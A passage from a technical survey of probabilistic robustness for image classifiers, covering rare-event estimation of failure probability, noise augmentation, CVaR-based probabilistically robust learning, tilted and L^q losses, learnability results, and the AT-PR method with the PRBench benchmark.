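At each step, Tit and colleagues' algorithm discards only the perturbation with the lowest margin. It replaces it with a copy of another, which it moves at random while keeping the copy's margin above the discarded one's. The model fails the test if all the margins rise above zero before m steps have passed, and passes otherwise. With ideal replacements, each step lowers the logarithm of the remaining probability by a random amount that averages 1/N and has a known distribution, so they could calculate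 the m that gives exactly the chosen error level.

With two perturbations and α = 1%, a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ needs at most 64 steps, and a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ needs 167. Each step takes about 50 network evaluations, so a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 3,200. Plain sampling would need about 46 billion draws without an error to support the same claim.

Tit and colleagues report that their method needs four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues' method. That figure compares single iterations, but an iteration of the older method removes 90% of the remaining probability, while an iteration of the newer one, with two perturbations, removes about 40%. Over a whole run at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the same settings reduce computation by a factor of about 3,000. Unlike the older method, a run with two perturbations can support a pass or a fail but not a precise estimate of P.

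A model that passes the test is called certified, but passing does not prove that the model is robust. A model with no adversarial examples always passes, but a model with some can pass too, and usually will if P is far below ρ. The error level is exact only if each replacement is independent of the remaining perturbations, which is true only in the limit of many moves. With two perturbations, every replacement starts as a copy of the sole survivor, so the accuracy of the error level depends heavily on how far 50 moves can take the copy from the survivor.

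Both methods move the samples without using gradients, although gradients are easy to compute for neural networks. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, used the gradient to steer the moves towards errors. A hard cut-off at each level doesn't suit gradient-guided moves, so they replaced it with a gradual one. Each perturbation that doesn't fool the model gets a weight of $e^{\beta s}$, where s is its margin, which is negative, and β rises in stages from zero. As β grows, the weight concentrates on perturbations that do fool the model.

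They first tested the estimator on a linear model with a known failure probability, running each method 200 times and counting each gradient as two network evaluations. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods had a modest advantage over methods without gradients, which disappeared with a larger computing budget. At 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were clearly more accurate at every budget. A linear model is an easy case for gradients because the direction towards an error is the same everywhere.

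Tit and colleagues also noted that rare-event methods tend to underestimate P. A method can be right on average and still give too low a result in most runs, with a few very high results making up the difference. An underestimate makes a network look safer than it is, so a run that gives a reassuringly small P is worth repeating.

In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) proposed another way to measure the same probability, P, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues derived a lower bound on 1 − P as a target for training.

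### Training on the average

Benjie Wang, Webb and Rainforth had already made the failure rate a training target in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (posted in 2019, published in 2021). They averaged P over inputs as well as perturbations, which gives the model's overall error rate under noise. Minimising this average is the same as noise augmentation when a smooth loss replaces the 0-1 loss. They presented reducing this error rate as a goal in its own right for models that will face random noise, not as a defence against attackers.

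One random perturbation per example was enough to estimate the average of P, and using five gave similar results. Estimating P for a single image can take millions of draws, but a few fragile images dominate the average. Suppose P is 50% on 1% of the images and one in a million on the rest. The average is about 0.5%, and one draw for each of 10,000 images will produce around 50 errors, enough for a reasonable estimate. If P on the robust images rose a hundredfold, the average would rise only to about 0.51%. The average therefore needs few draws per image because it is insensitive to the small probabilities that splitting was designed to find.

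Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 in four ways. The smaller noise budget was roughly 8/255 and the larger about 25/255. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on the training images, then on the test images.

| Training method | Clean | Smaller noise | Larger noise | PGD at about 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 / 92.9 | 94.9 / 89.4 | 60.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
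| Smaller noise | 98.0 / 92.2 | 98.1 / 92.4 | 79.9 / 76.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Larger noise | 93.7 / 87.9 | 94.1 / 88.1 | 95.6 / 89.9 | 3.1 / 3.0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 96.3 / 88.1 | 96.3 / 88.1 | 94.9 / 86.1 | 67.3 / 40.1 |

Training on noise clearly helped against noise here, unlike in Robey and colleagues' results. It raised accuracy by 32 points under the larger noise, but by only three under the smaller noise, where the ordinary network was already fairly accurate. Networks trained on the same noise they were tested on also beat the adversarially trained network by about four points, and took about a sixth of the time to train. But adversarial training did better when the noise was larger than expected, with a test accuracy of 86.1% under the larger noise, compared with 76.0% for the network trained on the smaller noise.

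An engineer who doesn't know exactly what noise a network will face can compensate by training it on stronger noise. In an MNIST experiment by Wang and colleagues, this improved accuracy under strong noise but reduced it on clean images. Training on Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces very large changes, also gave decent results under uniform noise.

The two kinds of training achieve their average results differently. On more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, both the noise-trained and the adversarially trained network were correct under essentially all of the smaller noise. On the remaining images, the adversarially trained network was mostly right under either nearly every perturbation or almost none. The noise-trained network was right some of the time on many of them, which accounts for its higher average. Wang and colleagues compared this to medical scans, where it would mean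 more correct diagnoses overall. It would be of little use to someone who needs a very low P on each individual scan.

The table also shows how well each kind of robustness carries over from training images to new ones. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls by 27.2 points under PGD but by at most 8.8 points under noise, so the larger drop reflects the worst-case standard as well as the way the network was trained. For the noise-trained networks, accuracy on the matching noise falls by 5.7 points, close to the ordinary network's 5.8-point drop on clean images.

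Wang and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. Low complexity guarantees a small gap between training and test performance. For the loss under noise, they proved an upper bound on the gap that grows only logarithmically with the width of the network's largest layer, as the bound for ordinary loss does. For the worst-case loss, they relied on an earlier result that the complexity is at least proportional to the square root of the number of input values. They acknowledged that high complexity allows a large gap but doesn't prove one exists, so the case against the worst-case standard rests mainly on the experiments. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues also found smaller gaps for methods that train on random perturbations, although adversarial training gave higher probabilistic robustness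 in most cases.

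## Probabilistically robust learning: ignoring a small fraction of perturbations

A network with a low average failure rate can still fail far too often on some images. Suppose one network has a success probability P of 0.1% on every image, while another has P = 10% on 1% of the images and zero on the rest. Both average 0.1%. If an engineer can accept at most 1% on any single image, the first network meets that limit on every image, while the second exceeds it on one image in a hundred.

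Robey and colleagues built a limit of this kind into training. Their method, probabilistically robust learning, tries to minimise the share of inputs on which P exceeds the tolerance ρ:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\Pr_{\delta\sim r}[f(x+\delta)\neq y] > \rho\big\}\Big]$$

The loss is zero when P is just below ρ, but when P is just above ρ, it is as large as when P = 100%. The clean input has no special status among the perturbed ones, so a model can misclassify it and still count as robust at that input.

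Robey and colleagues suspected that a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training. If so, a model allowed to get those few wrong could keep its accuracy. The idea resembles chance-constrained optimisation, which dates from the 1950s and requires a plan to satisfy its constraints with high probability instead of always. Control engineers use similar methods.

### A graded version of the tolerance

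Gradient-based training can't minimise this count directly, because a small change to θ usually leaves it unchanged. For smooth losses such as cross-entropy, Robey and colleagues used the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest loss level that at most a fraction ρ of perturbations exceed:

$$u(\rho) = \min\big\{u : \Pr_{\delta\sim r}[L(\theta,x+\delta,y) > u] \le \rho\big\}$$

Training would then minimise the average of u(ρ) over inputs. With the 0-1 loss, u(ρ) is 1 when P > ρ and 0 otherwise, which gives back the original count.

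Suppose 100 perturbations of an image are equally likely. The loss is 0.1 for 95 of them, so the network gives the true label a probability of about 90%. The loss is 3 for the other five, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The average loss is 0.245 and the maximum is 3. The essential supremum is 0.1 at ρ = 10%, because only 5% of perturbations have a higher loss, and 3 at ρ = 1%.

Robey and colleagues state that ρ = 1/2 recovers the average loss if the perturbation distribution is symmetric, as uniform and Gaussian noise are. This isn't true in general, because the distribution of the losses would have to be symmetric. In the example, ρ = 1/2 allows half of the perturbations to have losses above u(1/2) = 0.1, which is well below the average loss of 0.245.

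The essential supremum is a poor target for training. At ρ = 10%, the losses of the five bad perturbations could rise from 3 to 300 without changing it, so its gradient does not depend on them. It also jumps from 3 to 0.1 as ρ reaches 5%. Robey and colleagues therefore replaced it with conditional value at risk (CVaR, which they write with subscript 1 − ρ), the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. In the example, the worst 10% consists of the five perturbations with loss 3 and five with loss 0.1, so CVaR is 1.55.

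CVaR is never below the essential supremum at the same ρ, so a low CVaR guarantees a low essential supremum. Nemirovski and Shapiro showed in 2007 that it is the tightest convex upper bound. Its main practical advantage is that it is the solution of a simple minimisation over a single number α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\max(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

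In the example with ρ = 10%, α = 0 gives 2.45, α = 0.1 gives 1.55 and α = 1 gives 2. The best α is 0.1, which is the essential supremum. The function is convex in α for any network, so finding its minimum is much easier than finding the worst perturbation.

The replacement also changes which errors the network is trained to correct. The original objective at ρ = 10% would let the network get the five bad perturbations wrong. In the CVaR formula with α = 0.1, only those five have losses above α, so the whole gradient comes from the errors that the original objective would tolerate.

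### The training algorithm

Robey and colleagues set out the method in twelve lines. Each image j in a batch has its own threshold α_j.

- Line 1 lists the settings: the number of draws M, the number of threshold updates T, the batch size B, the tolerance ρ, the distribution r and two step sizes, η_α for the thresholds and η for the network.
- Lines 2 and 3 go through the training data batch by batch, over and over, until the network settles.
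- Line 4 begins T rounds of threshold updates.
- Line 5 draws M random perturbations from r.
- Line 6 finds the share of these draws on which image j's loss is at least α_j, and computes the slope g_j = 1 − share/ρ.
- Line 7 subtracts η_α g_j from α_j. The threshold rises if more than a fraction ρ of the draws reach it, and falls if fewer do.
- Line 8 ends the threshold updates.
- Line 9 adds up max(L − α_j, 0) over all the draws and images, divides by ρMB, and takes the gradient with respect to θ. Draws below the threshold contribute nothing.
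- Line 10 moves θ a step of size η against this gradient, and lines 11 and 12 close the two outer loops.

They set η_α = 1 and chose M = 20 because more draws gave more robust networks. More than ten threshold updates brought little further benefit.

These settings don't suit a tolerance of 1%. Twenty draws include one of the worst 1% of perturbations only about 18% of the time. A single draw above the threshold counts as a share of 5%, so lines 6 and 7 raise the threshold by 4. If no draw reaches the threshold, they lower it by 1. The loss on a well-classified image is around 0.1, so steps this large can easily move the threshold above all the losses. Line 9 then gives a gradient of zero, and the image has no effect on the network.

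Robey and colleagues chose the ρ for training by cross-validation, trying several values from 0.01 to 4.0 and keeping the one that did best on held-out data. To their surprise, larger values tended to give more probabilistic robustness. They suggested this might be because training is unstable at small ρ.

A ρ above 1 is meaningless as a fraction of perturbations. In the algorithm, it makes the slope in line 6 positive whatever the losses are, so the threshold keeps falling until it is below all the losses. Line 9 then gives the average gradient over all the draws, divided by ρ, which is the same as noise augmentation with 20 draws per image and a smaller step size.

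The claim that the method needs considerably less compute than adversarial training is also hard to reconcile with the settings. With M = 20 and T = 10, lines 5 and 6 evaluate 200 perturbed copies of each image per update, while the PGD training used for comparison takes ten gradient steps. A gradient step takes a few times as much compute as an evaluation, but far less than twenty times as much, so the method would need less compute than PGD training only with a smaller M or T.

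### Two other scales between average and maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had proposed a different scale in 2021. They raise the loss to a power q, average it over perturbations and take the q-th root. (This q is an exponent and has nothing to do with the landing probability.)

$$\|L\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

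This is the L^q norm of the loss. At q = 1 it is the average. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and the norm approaches the maximum.

The tilted loss does something similar with exponentials:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[e^{\,t\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)}\big]$$

The tilted loss goes from the average, as t approaches 0, to the maximum as t grows. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, applied it across training examples rather than perturbations. A positive t gives more weight to the examples the model does worst on, which can help small classes, and a negative t gives less weight to outliers such as mislabelled data. They left adversarial robustness to future work, and Robey and colleagues applied the formula to perturbations for their comparison. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that variants of it are much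 older. It is also called the entropic loss because, as *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) notes, the tilted risk over a whole population equals the entropic risk that Howard and Matheson studied in 1972.

The next table shows each measure for the example and for a second case, in which only 0.1% of perturbations have a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss of 0.1.

| Measure | 5% bad perturbations | 0.1% bad perturbations |
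|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Essential supremum, ρ = 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Essential supremum, ρ = 1% | 3 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1.55 | 0.13 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 3 | 0.39 |
| L^q norm, q = 2 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| L^q norm, q = 10 | 2.22 | 1.50 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Tilted loss, t = 10 | 2.70 | 2.31 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 |

When the bad perturbations become fifty times rarer, the tilted loss at t = 10 barely changes, while CVaR over the worst 10% falls by more than 90%. Robey and colleagues object to q and t mainly because neither corresponds to a share of perturbations, so an engineer who can accept a 1% failure rate cannot work out which value to use. This is a fair criticism of the objectives but a weaker one of training, since they also chose ρ by trial and error, from a range that went beyond 1.

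Both alternatives are hard to train with. The gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the gradients for individual perturbations, with weights proportional to $e^{tL}$, where $L$ is the perturbation's loss. At $t = 1$, a perturbation with loss 3 gets 18 times the weight of one with loss 0.1. At $t = 10$, it gets about four trillion times the weight, so a single sampled perturbation can determine the whole update. Robey and colleagues report that the gradient becomes unstable when $t$ is large.

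The difficulty with the L^q norm is estimating it. For large q, nearly all of the average comes from rare perturbations with high losses, and plain sampling misses them, just as it misses rare errors. Rice and colleagues used path sampling instead. Let z(k) be the average of $L^k$ over perturbations, so that the norm is $z(q)^{1/q}$. The rate at which log z(k) grows with k equals the average of log L over perturbations drawn with extra weight $L^k$. Since z(0) = 1, adding up this rate from k = 0 to k = q gives

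$$\log\|L\|_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_k}\big[\log L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\,dk, \qquad p_k(\delta)\propto L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^k\, r(\delta)$$

In practice, the algorithm raises k from 0 to q in m equal steps, draws one perturbation from $p_k$ at each step, and returns the geometric mean of the m losses. The draws begin as ordinary noise and gradually shift towards perturbations with high loss. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampling method, generates each perturbation from the previous one and reflects it off the boundary when it would leave the ball.

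For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.03, plain sampling gave 1.216 at q = 1,000 and path sampling gave 4.991. The higher figure is the better one here, because both methods tend to miss high losses. These are the path-sampling estimates for three networks, with the loss under PGD in the last column:

| Training method | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
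| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Noise augmentation | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial training | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained on noise has the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and the adversarially trained network has the lowest from q = 100 onwards. Comparing them only at the smallest and largest q would not show where the ranking changes. The adversarially trained network's loss barely changes until q is very large.

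Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks on the norm itself. At q = 1,000, training with path sampling estimates gave a loss of 1.646 under PGD, compared with 3.488 for plain sampling at the same number of iterations and 0.270 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they found that the method needed too much computation to train well, because every estimate needs many samples and each sample needs several gradient steps.

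### Why the accuracy cost vanishes in high dimensions

The main theoretical argument for the tolerance concerns a simple classification problem. Points from two classes follow Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and centres at μ and −μ. The perturbations are uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius ε. Robey and colleagues compared the lowest achievable risk at tolerance ρ with the lowest achievable error on clean points. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any ρ above 0 and up to 1/2, but doesn't shrink as d grows when ρ = 0. They proved a similar result for linear regression, and described the vanishing trade-off as "a blessing of high dimensions".

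The geometry behind this result is less encouraging. The best classifier here is linear, so its boundary is flat. A perturbation causes an error if it moves the point across the boundary, and the perturbations that do so form a spherical cap, the piece of the ball that a flat cut slices off. At tolerance ρ, a correctly classified point passes if the cap on the far side of the boundary holds at most a fraction ρ of the ball's volume. The point therefore has to be at least as far from the boundary as the centre of the ball is from a cap of volume ρ. When d is large, this distance is approximately

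$$v_\rho \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. For ρ = 1% it is 2.33. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55.4. The cap then begins about 0.042ε from the centre.

To pass the 1% standard, a point needs to be only about 4% as far from the boundary as the worst-case standard requires. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, random changes mostly cancel along the direction toward the boundary. Making the tolerance much stricter increases the required distance only slightly. At a tolerance of one in a million, the distance is still only 0.086ε, and raising it to half of ε would take a tolerance below 10⁻¹⁹⁰.

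For example, suppose the two classes are equally common, each centre is at distance 2 from the boundary, and ε = 1. The best classifier gets 2.3% of clean points wrong. Its risk is 2.5% at ρ = 1% and d = 3,072, and 15.9% under the worst-case standard. The classifier is the same in all three cases, because with equally common classes Robey and colleagues' formula gives the same boundary for every ρ. The trade-off therefore vanishes because the requirement has become weak, not because training has produced a better compromise between accuracy and robustness.

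Robey and colleagues' image experiments limit the change to each pixel separately instead of using a Euclidean ball, but the effect is similar. For a linear classifier with equal weights on all 3,072 input values, the 1% standard requires about 2.4% of the distance from the decision boundary that worst-case robustness requires.

A weak requirement may still be the right one. If a camera really produces uniform noise of size ε, a distance of 0.042ε is enough to keep the failure rate at 1%, and requiring more would be wasteful. But moving from ρ = 0 to any ρ that an engineer could check by sampling removes most of what worst-case robustness requires.

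### What the CIFAR-10 results show

Robey and colleagues measured quantile accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under at least a fraction 1 − ρ of random perturbations. They estimated it from 100 perturbations per image, so at ρ = 1% an image passes if it has at most one error. This makes the cutoff slightly imprecise, since an image with a true error rate of 2% still passes about 40% of the time.

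These are the results for some of the methods, all with a budget of 8/255. DALE is a variant of adversarial training that some of the same researchers proposed in 2021.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | ρ = 10% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 84.15% | 79.19% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 8.93% | 84.42% | 82.11% | 76.46% |
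| L^q norm | 85.07% | 3.24% | 79.50% | 77.96% | 74.76% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 83.77% | 83.53% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% |

The new method gives the highest quantile accuracy at every tolerance and loses only about half a point of clean accuracy. At ρ = 1% it reaches 88.55%, compared with 82.90% for the best alternative. In the table, the lead over the best alternative at each tolerance shrinks from 6.43 points at ρ = 5% to 5.65 at ρ = 1%, although according to the paper's text it is more than six points at ρ = 1% and grows as ρ falls. On the other two datasets the lead at ρ = 1% is much smaller, at 1.8 points for SVHN and 0.2 for MNIST.

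The network classifies only 0.71% of images correctly under PGD, fewer than the ordinary network does. This is unsurprising given the spherical cap, because a network can keep its boundary a few per cent of ε away from most images, which is enough for 99% of random perturbations, and still leave nearly every image open to an attacker. In a separate experiment, Robey and colleagues found that lowering the ρ used in training increases accuracy under PGD and reduces clean accuracy. The algorithm can therefore move towards worst-case robustness, but the version that does best on random perturbations shows no gain under PGD over the ordinary network.

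Adversarial training falls behind mainly because its clean accuracy is lower, as with average accuracy under noise. DALE's quantile accuracy at ρ = 1% is 1.9 points below its clean accuracy, compared with 15.2 points for the ordinary network and 5.3 for the new method.

The weak results for noise augmentation are harder to explain. It made no difference here at any tolerance, although Wang and colleagues had found it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under similar noise by three points. The new method raised accuracy under noise by about 2.5 points, from 91.31% to 93.77%, so part of the new method's lead may come from a poor baseline. And if cross-validation picked a ρ of 1 or more for CIFAR-10, the winning method was a form of noise augmentation with more draws per image. The tilted loss and the L^q norm both did worse than ordinary training at every tolerance, probably more because they are hard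 to train than because the objectives are flawed. Other researchers later retested the method.

### How many examples learning takes

Robey and colleagues also argued that a tolerance makes robust models easier to learn from limited data. Learning theorists measure this difficulty by how many training examples a learner needs before the rule it picks from a family does nearly as well on new data as the best rule in that family. For ordinary classification, that number depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points to which its rules can assign every possible pattern of labels. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner can succeed by picking the rule with the fewest errors on enough training data.

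With worst-case robustness this can fail, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019. Robey and colleagues adapted their construction to show that a tolerance can help. The construction uses m inputs whose perturbation balls don't overlap. Every rule in the family outputs 1 almost everywhere but 0 in tiny pockets inside some of the balls, and different rules have pockets in different balls. Under the worst-case standard, a single pocket in an input's ball makes the rule fail at that input. Since the family includes a rule for each of the 2ᵐ patterns of success and failure, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to m. If the tolerance is larger than the combined size of a rule's pockets, the pockets no longer make the rule fail, and the number of examples falls to that of ordinary learning.

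This proof shows that such families exist, but it does not cover neural networks. The tolerance helps in this family because it makes all the rules equally good at every input, so there is nothing left to learn. The reduction in sample complexity is also modest, since m grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ and is 21 for a tolerance of one in a million, although Robey and colleagues call the reduction exponential. The paper's summary omits the qualification and describes the sample complexity of probabilistically robust learning as "the same as" that of ordinary training. Robey later repeated this wording.

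Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning*, later retitled *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, showed that this advantage does not always hold. For every ρ below 1, they constructed a family with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn at that tolerance. A proper learner must return a rule from the family, just as ordinary training returns a network of the chosen architecture.

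Their construction adds one more pocket to each ball. The pocket has probability exactly ρ, and every rule in the family is wrong in it. A rule that is wrong only there has P equal to ρ, which still passes, but being wrong in any other pocket, however small, makes P exceed the limit. The small pockets therefore matter again, and the problem is as hard as it was in the worst case.

A proper learner can then fail roughly as follows. The family is restricted to rules that fail at exactly half of the inputs, and the data come from the half where one particular rule succeeds. A limited sample misses some of these inputs, and the learner can't tell the missed inputs apart from those where that rule fails. Whatever rule it returns fails at half of all the inputs, probably including some that the sample missed. Raman and colleagues proved that, for any number of examples, there is such a family and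 a data distribution for which some rule has zero risk, yet the learner's rule has a risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A learner free to go outside the family could return a rule that is right everywhere.

The sharp threshold causes the trouble, since an arbitrarily small change in P can turn a pass into a failure. Raman and colleagues showed that learning becomes possible again if the loss changes gradually with P. Any family with a finite VC dimension is then learnable, simply by minimising the loss on the training data. P itself is one such loss, and corresponds to noise augmentation. Another is

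$$\min\!\Big(\frac{P}{\rho},\,1\Big)$$

which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as P goes from 0 to ρ. The price is that the number of examples in their guarantee grows roughly as 1/ρ².

This second loss is the same as CVaR. With the 0-1 loss, the average over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations is 1 if the fraction P that cause errors is at least ρ, and P/ρ otherwise. Robey and colleagues chose CVaR because it is easy to optimise, but it also removes the obstacle to learning. The guarantee covers the 0-1 loss, but training uses cross-entropy and may not find the best network.

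Another approach keeps the tolerance for the learner's rule at, say, ρ = 10%, but compares that rule with the best one at a stricter tolerance, such as 5%. Minimising the training risk at the stricter tolerance is then enough to learn any family with a finite VC dimension. The proof uses a loss that rises gradually between the two tolerances, so the number of examples needed depends on the gap between them. Moving the stricter tolerance from 5% to 9% shrinks the gap from five percentage points to one and multiplies the number of examples by about 25.

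The last of these results is that if the learner minimises the worst-case loss on enough training data, as adversarial training tries to do, its risk at tolerance ρ will be at most slightly above the lowest worst-case risk in the family. More data allows a smaller ρ. The learner doesn't need to know the perturbation distribution, because the guarantee holds for every fixed distribution over the allowed perturbations. An engineer who can't describe the noise in advance could therefore still get a probabilistic guarantee by training against the worst case. However, the guarantee holds only if training finds the rule with the lowest worst-case loss, and PGD isn't guaranteed to find it for a neural network.

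## Training against wide regions of error, and the benchmark that tested it

A network trained against the worst case should also resist random noise, as Raman and colleagues proved under ideal conditions. But someone who mainly cares about noise might train on a different perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training uses the one with the highest loss, even if the errors around it fill only a tiny region. Noise is more likely to land in a large region of errors, even if the loss there is moderate. In *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced AT-PR, which trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the widest region of errors.

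For example, suppose the errors near an image lie in two regions along one direction. The first is 0.001 wide, with a loss that reaches 5, and the second is 0.01 wide, with a loss that reaches only 1.5. Ordinary adversarial training picks a point in the first region, while AT-PR picks one in the second, which uniform noise along that direction would hit ten times as often.

### The min-max problem

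Zhao gives the objective in his survey. With ε for the budget, it is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta,\,k}\; k\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;\; \mathrm{PR}(x+\delta,\,k)=0$$

Here PR(x + δ, k) is the probabilistic robustness in a ball of radius k around the adversarial example x + δ. Setting it to zero means the model is wrong everywhere in this smaller ball, except on a set of probability zero. The inner problem finds the largest such ball centred within the budget, and the goal of training is to shrink it.

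The formula works only if an error means a prediction that differs from the true label. Zhao's own definition compares each prediction with the one at the centre of the ball. Under that definition, the constraint would require the model to classify every neighbour of an adversarial example differently from the example itself.

The radius k is a poor indicator of how often noise causes an error in an image with thousands of pixels. For a linear classifier with two classes and perturbations in a Euclidean ball, the highest loss and the widest region of errors are at the same point, which lies straight across the decision boundary at the edge of the budget. If the clean image is at distance m from the boundary, then k = ε − m. For a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of m = 0.086ε is enough to reduce P to one in a million, but k is still 0.914ε.

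To bring k to zero, training would have to remove every region of errors within the budget. This is the worst-case standard, except that isolated error points are allowed. AT-PR can therefore correct errors in a different order from ordinary adversarial training, but a network that solved its training problem perfectly would be robust in the worst case. This may explain why AT-PR resisted attacks almost as well as ordinary adversarial training.

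### Searching for the widest region

No known method solves the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues approximated it. For each training image, the search works like this:

1. Run PGD ten times from random starting points, each time with a random step size between 0.004 and 0.01 and a random number of steps between 7 and 12. This gives up to ten candidate adversarial examples.
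2. From each candidate, search for the nearby decision boundary, using at most 20 iterations.
3. Compare how far the regions of errors extend and keep the candidate with the widest one.
4. Train on this candidate, as in ordinary adversarial training.

A boundary search can overestimate a region's size. If it finds a correctly classified point at some distance from the candidate, k can't be larger than that distance, but there may be a closer boundary in a direction the search didn't try.

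The first step may also miss the widest region. If a random start leads to region j with probability $P_j$, then N runs find that region with probability $1-(1-P_j)^N$. Zhang and colleagues multiplied these probabilities over all the regions and concluded that the chance of finding every one approaches 1 as N grows. The conclusion is right, but the multiplication assumes that the discoveries are independent, and they aren't, because a run that ends in one region can't also end in another. With ten equally likely regions and ten runs, their formula gives a 1.4% chance of finding all ten, while the true figure is 0.04%. AT-PR needs only the widest region, but if 5% of starting points lead there, ten runs miss it 60% of the time.

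The search takes much more computation than the baseline adversarial training. Its ten PGD runs take about 95 gradient steps per image, compared with ten for the baseline, and the boundary searches require further computation.

Zhang and colleagues trained 38 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They reported that AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than ordinary adversarial training did, and more consistently across inputs, with "a smaller trade-off in model generalization".

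### Why a wider region might help on new images

Zhang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect better results on new images. They started from a bound of the following form, which belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds:

$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \mathrm{TV}(\Gamma,\Delta) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)+\log(1/\omega)}{2n}}$$

R is the error rate under natural noise on new data, and R̂ is the error rate on the n training examples. In the middle term, Δ is the distribution of natural noise, and Γ is the distribution of the perturbations that training generates. Their total variation, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The last term grows with the distance between Q, the distribution of the network's weights after training, and Π, a distribution chosen beforehand. The bound fails with probability at most ω.

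Zhang and colleagues argue that AT-PR has a lower bound because it picks its examples from wide regions, which brings Γ closer to Δ than in ordinary adversarial training. They assume this closeness rather than derive it, and they did not measure the total variation for either method.

The total variation is probably large for both methods. It is at least the difference between how often the training perturbations cause an error and how often natural noise does. If the training search finds an error for 30% of the images, and natural noise causes one 2% of the time, the total variation is at least 28%. The bound then can't guarantee an error rate below 28%, so it doesn't explain differences of a few points between networks.

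### How the benchmark compares training methods

Much the same team then compared AT-PR with a dozen other training methods in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *PRBench*. The paper evaluates 229 trained models (222 according to the abstract) across seven datasets and ten architectures. The datasets range from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the architectures range from a four-layer network to a vision transformer with 307 million parameters.

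The benchmark measured worst-case robustness as accuracy under PGD with 10 and 20 steps, under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, and under AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. For probabilistic robustness, it used 100 random perturbations of each test image. The noise was uniform, Gaussian or Laplace, which produces large values more often than Gaussian noise does. The budgets for colour images were 8/255 (about 0.03), 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The benchmark reported two scores based on P, the probability that a random perturbation makes the model misclassify an image. The first is the average of 1 − P, and the second is quantile accuracy, the share of images on which P is at most ρ, for ρ = 10%, 5% and 1%. Both scores exclude images that the model misclassifies without noise.

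They also recorded clean accuracy, training time and the generalisation gap, which is a model's score on its training images minus its score on new ones.

The benchmark ranked the methods by combining seven measures: clean accuracy, accuracy under 20-step PGD, the two noise scores, two generalisation gaps and training time. It rescaled each measure so that the worst result gets 0 and the best gets 1, then added them with equal weights. Forms of adversarial training consistently ranked highest in the combined results over all datasets and architectures.

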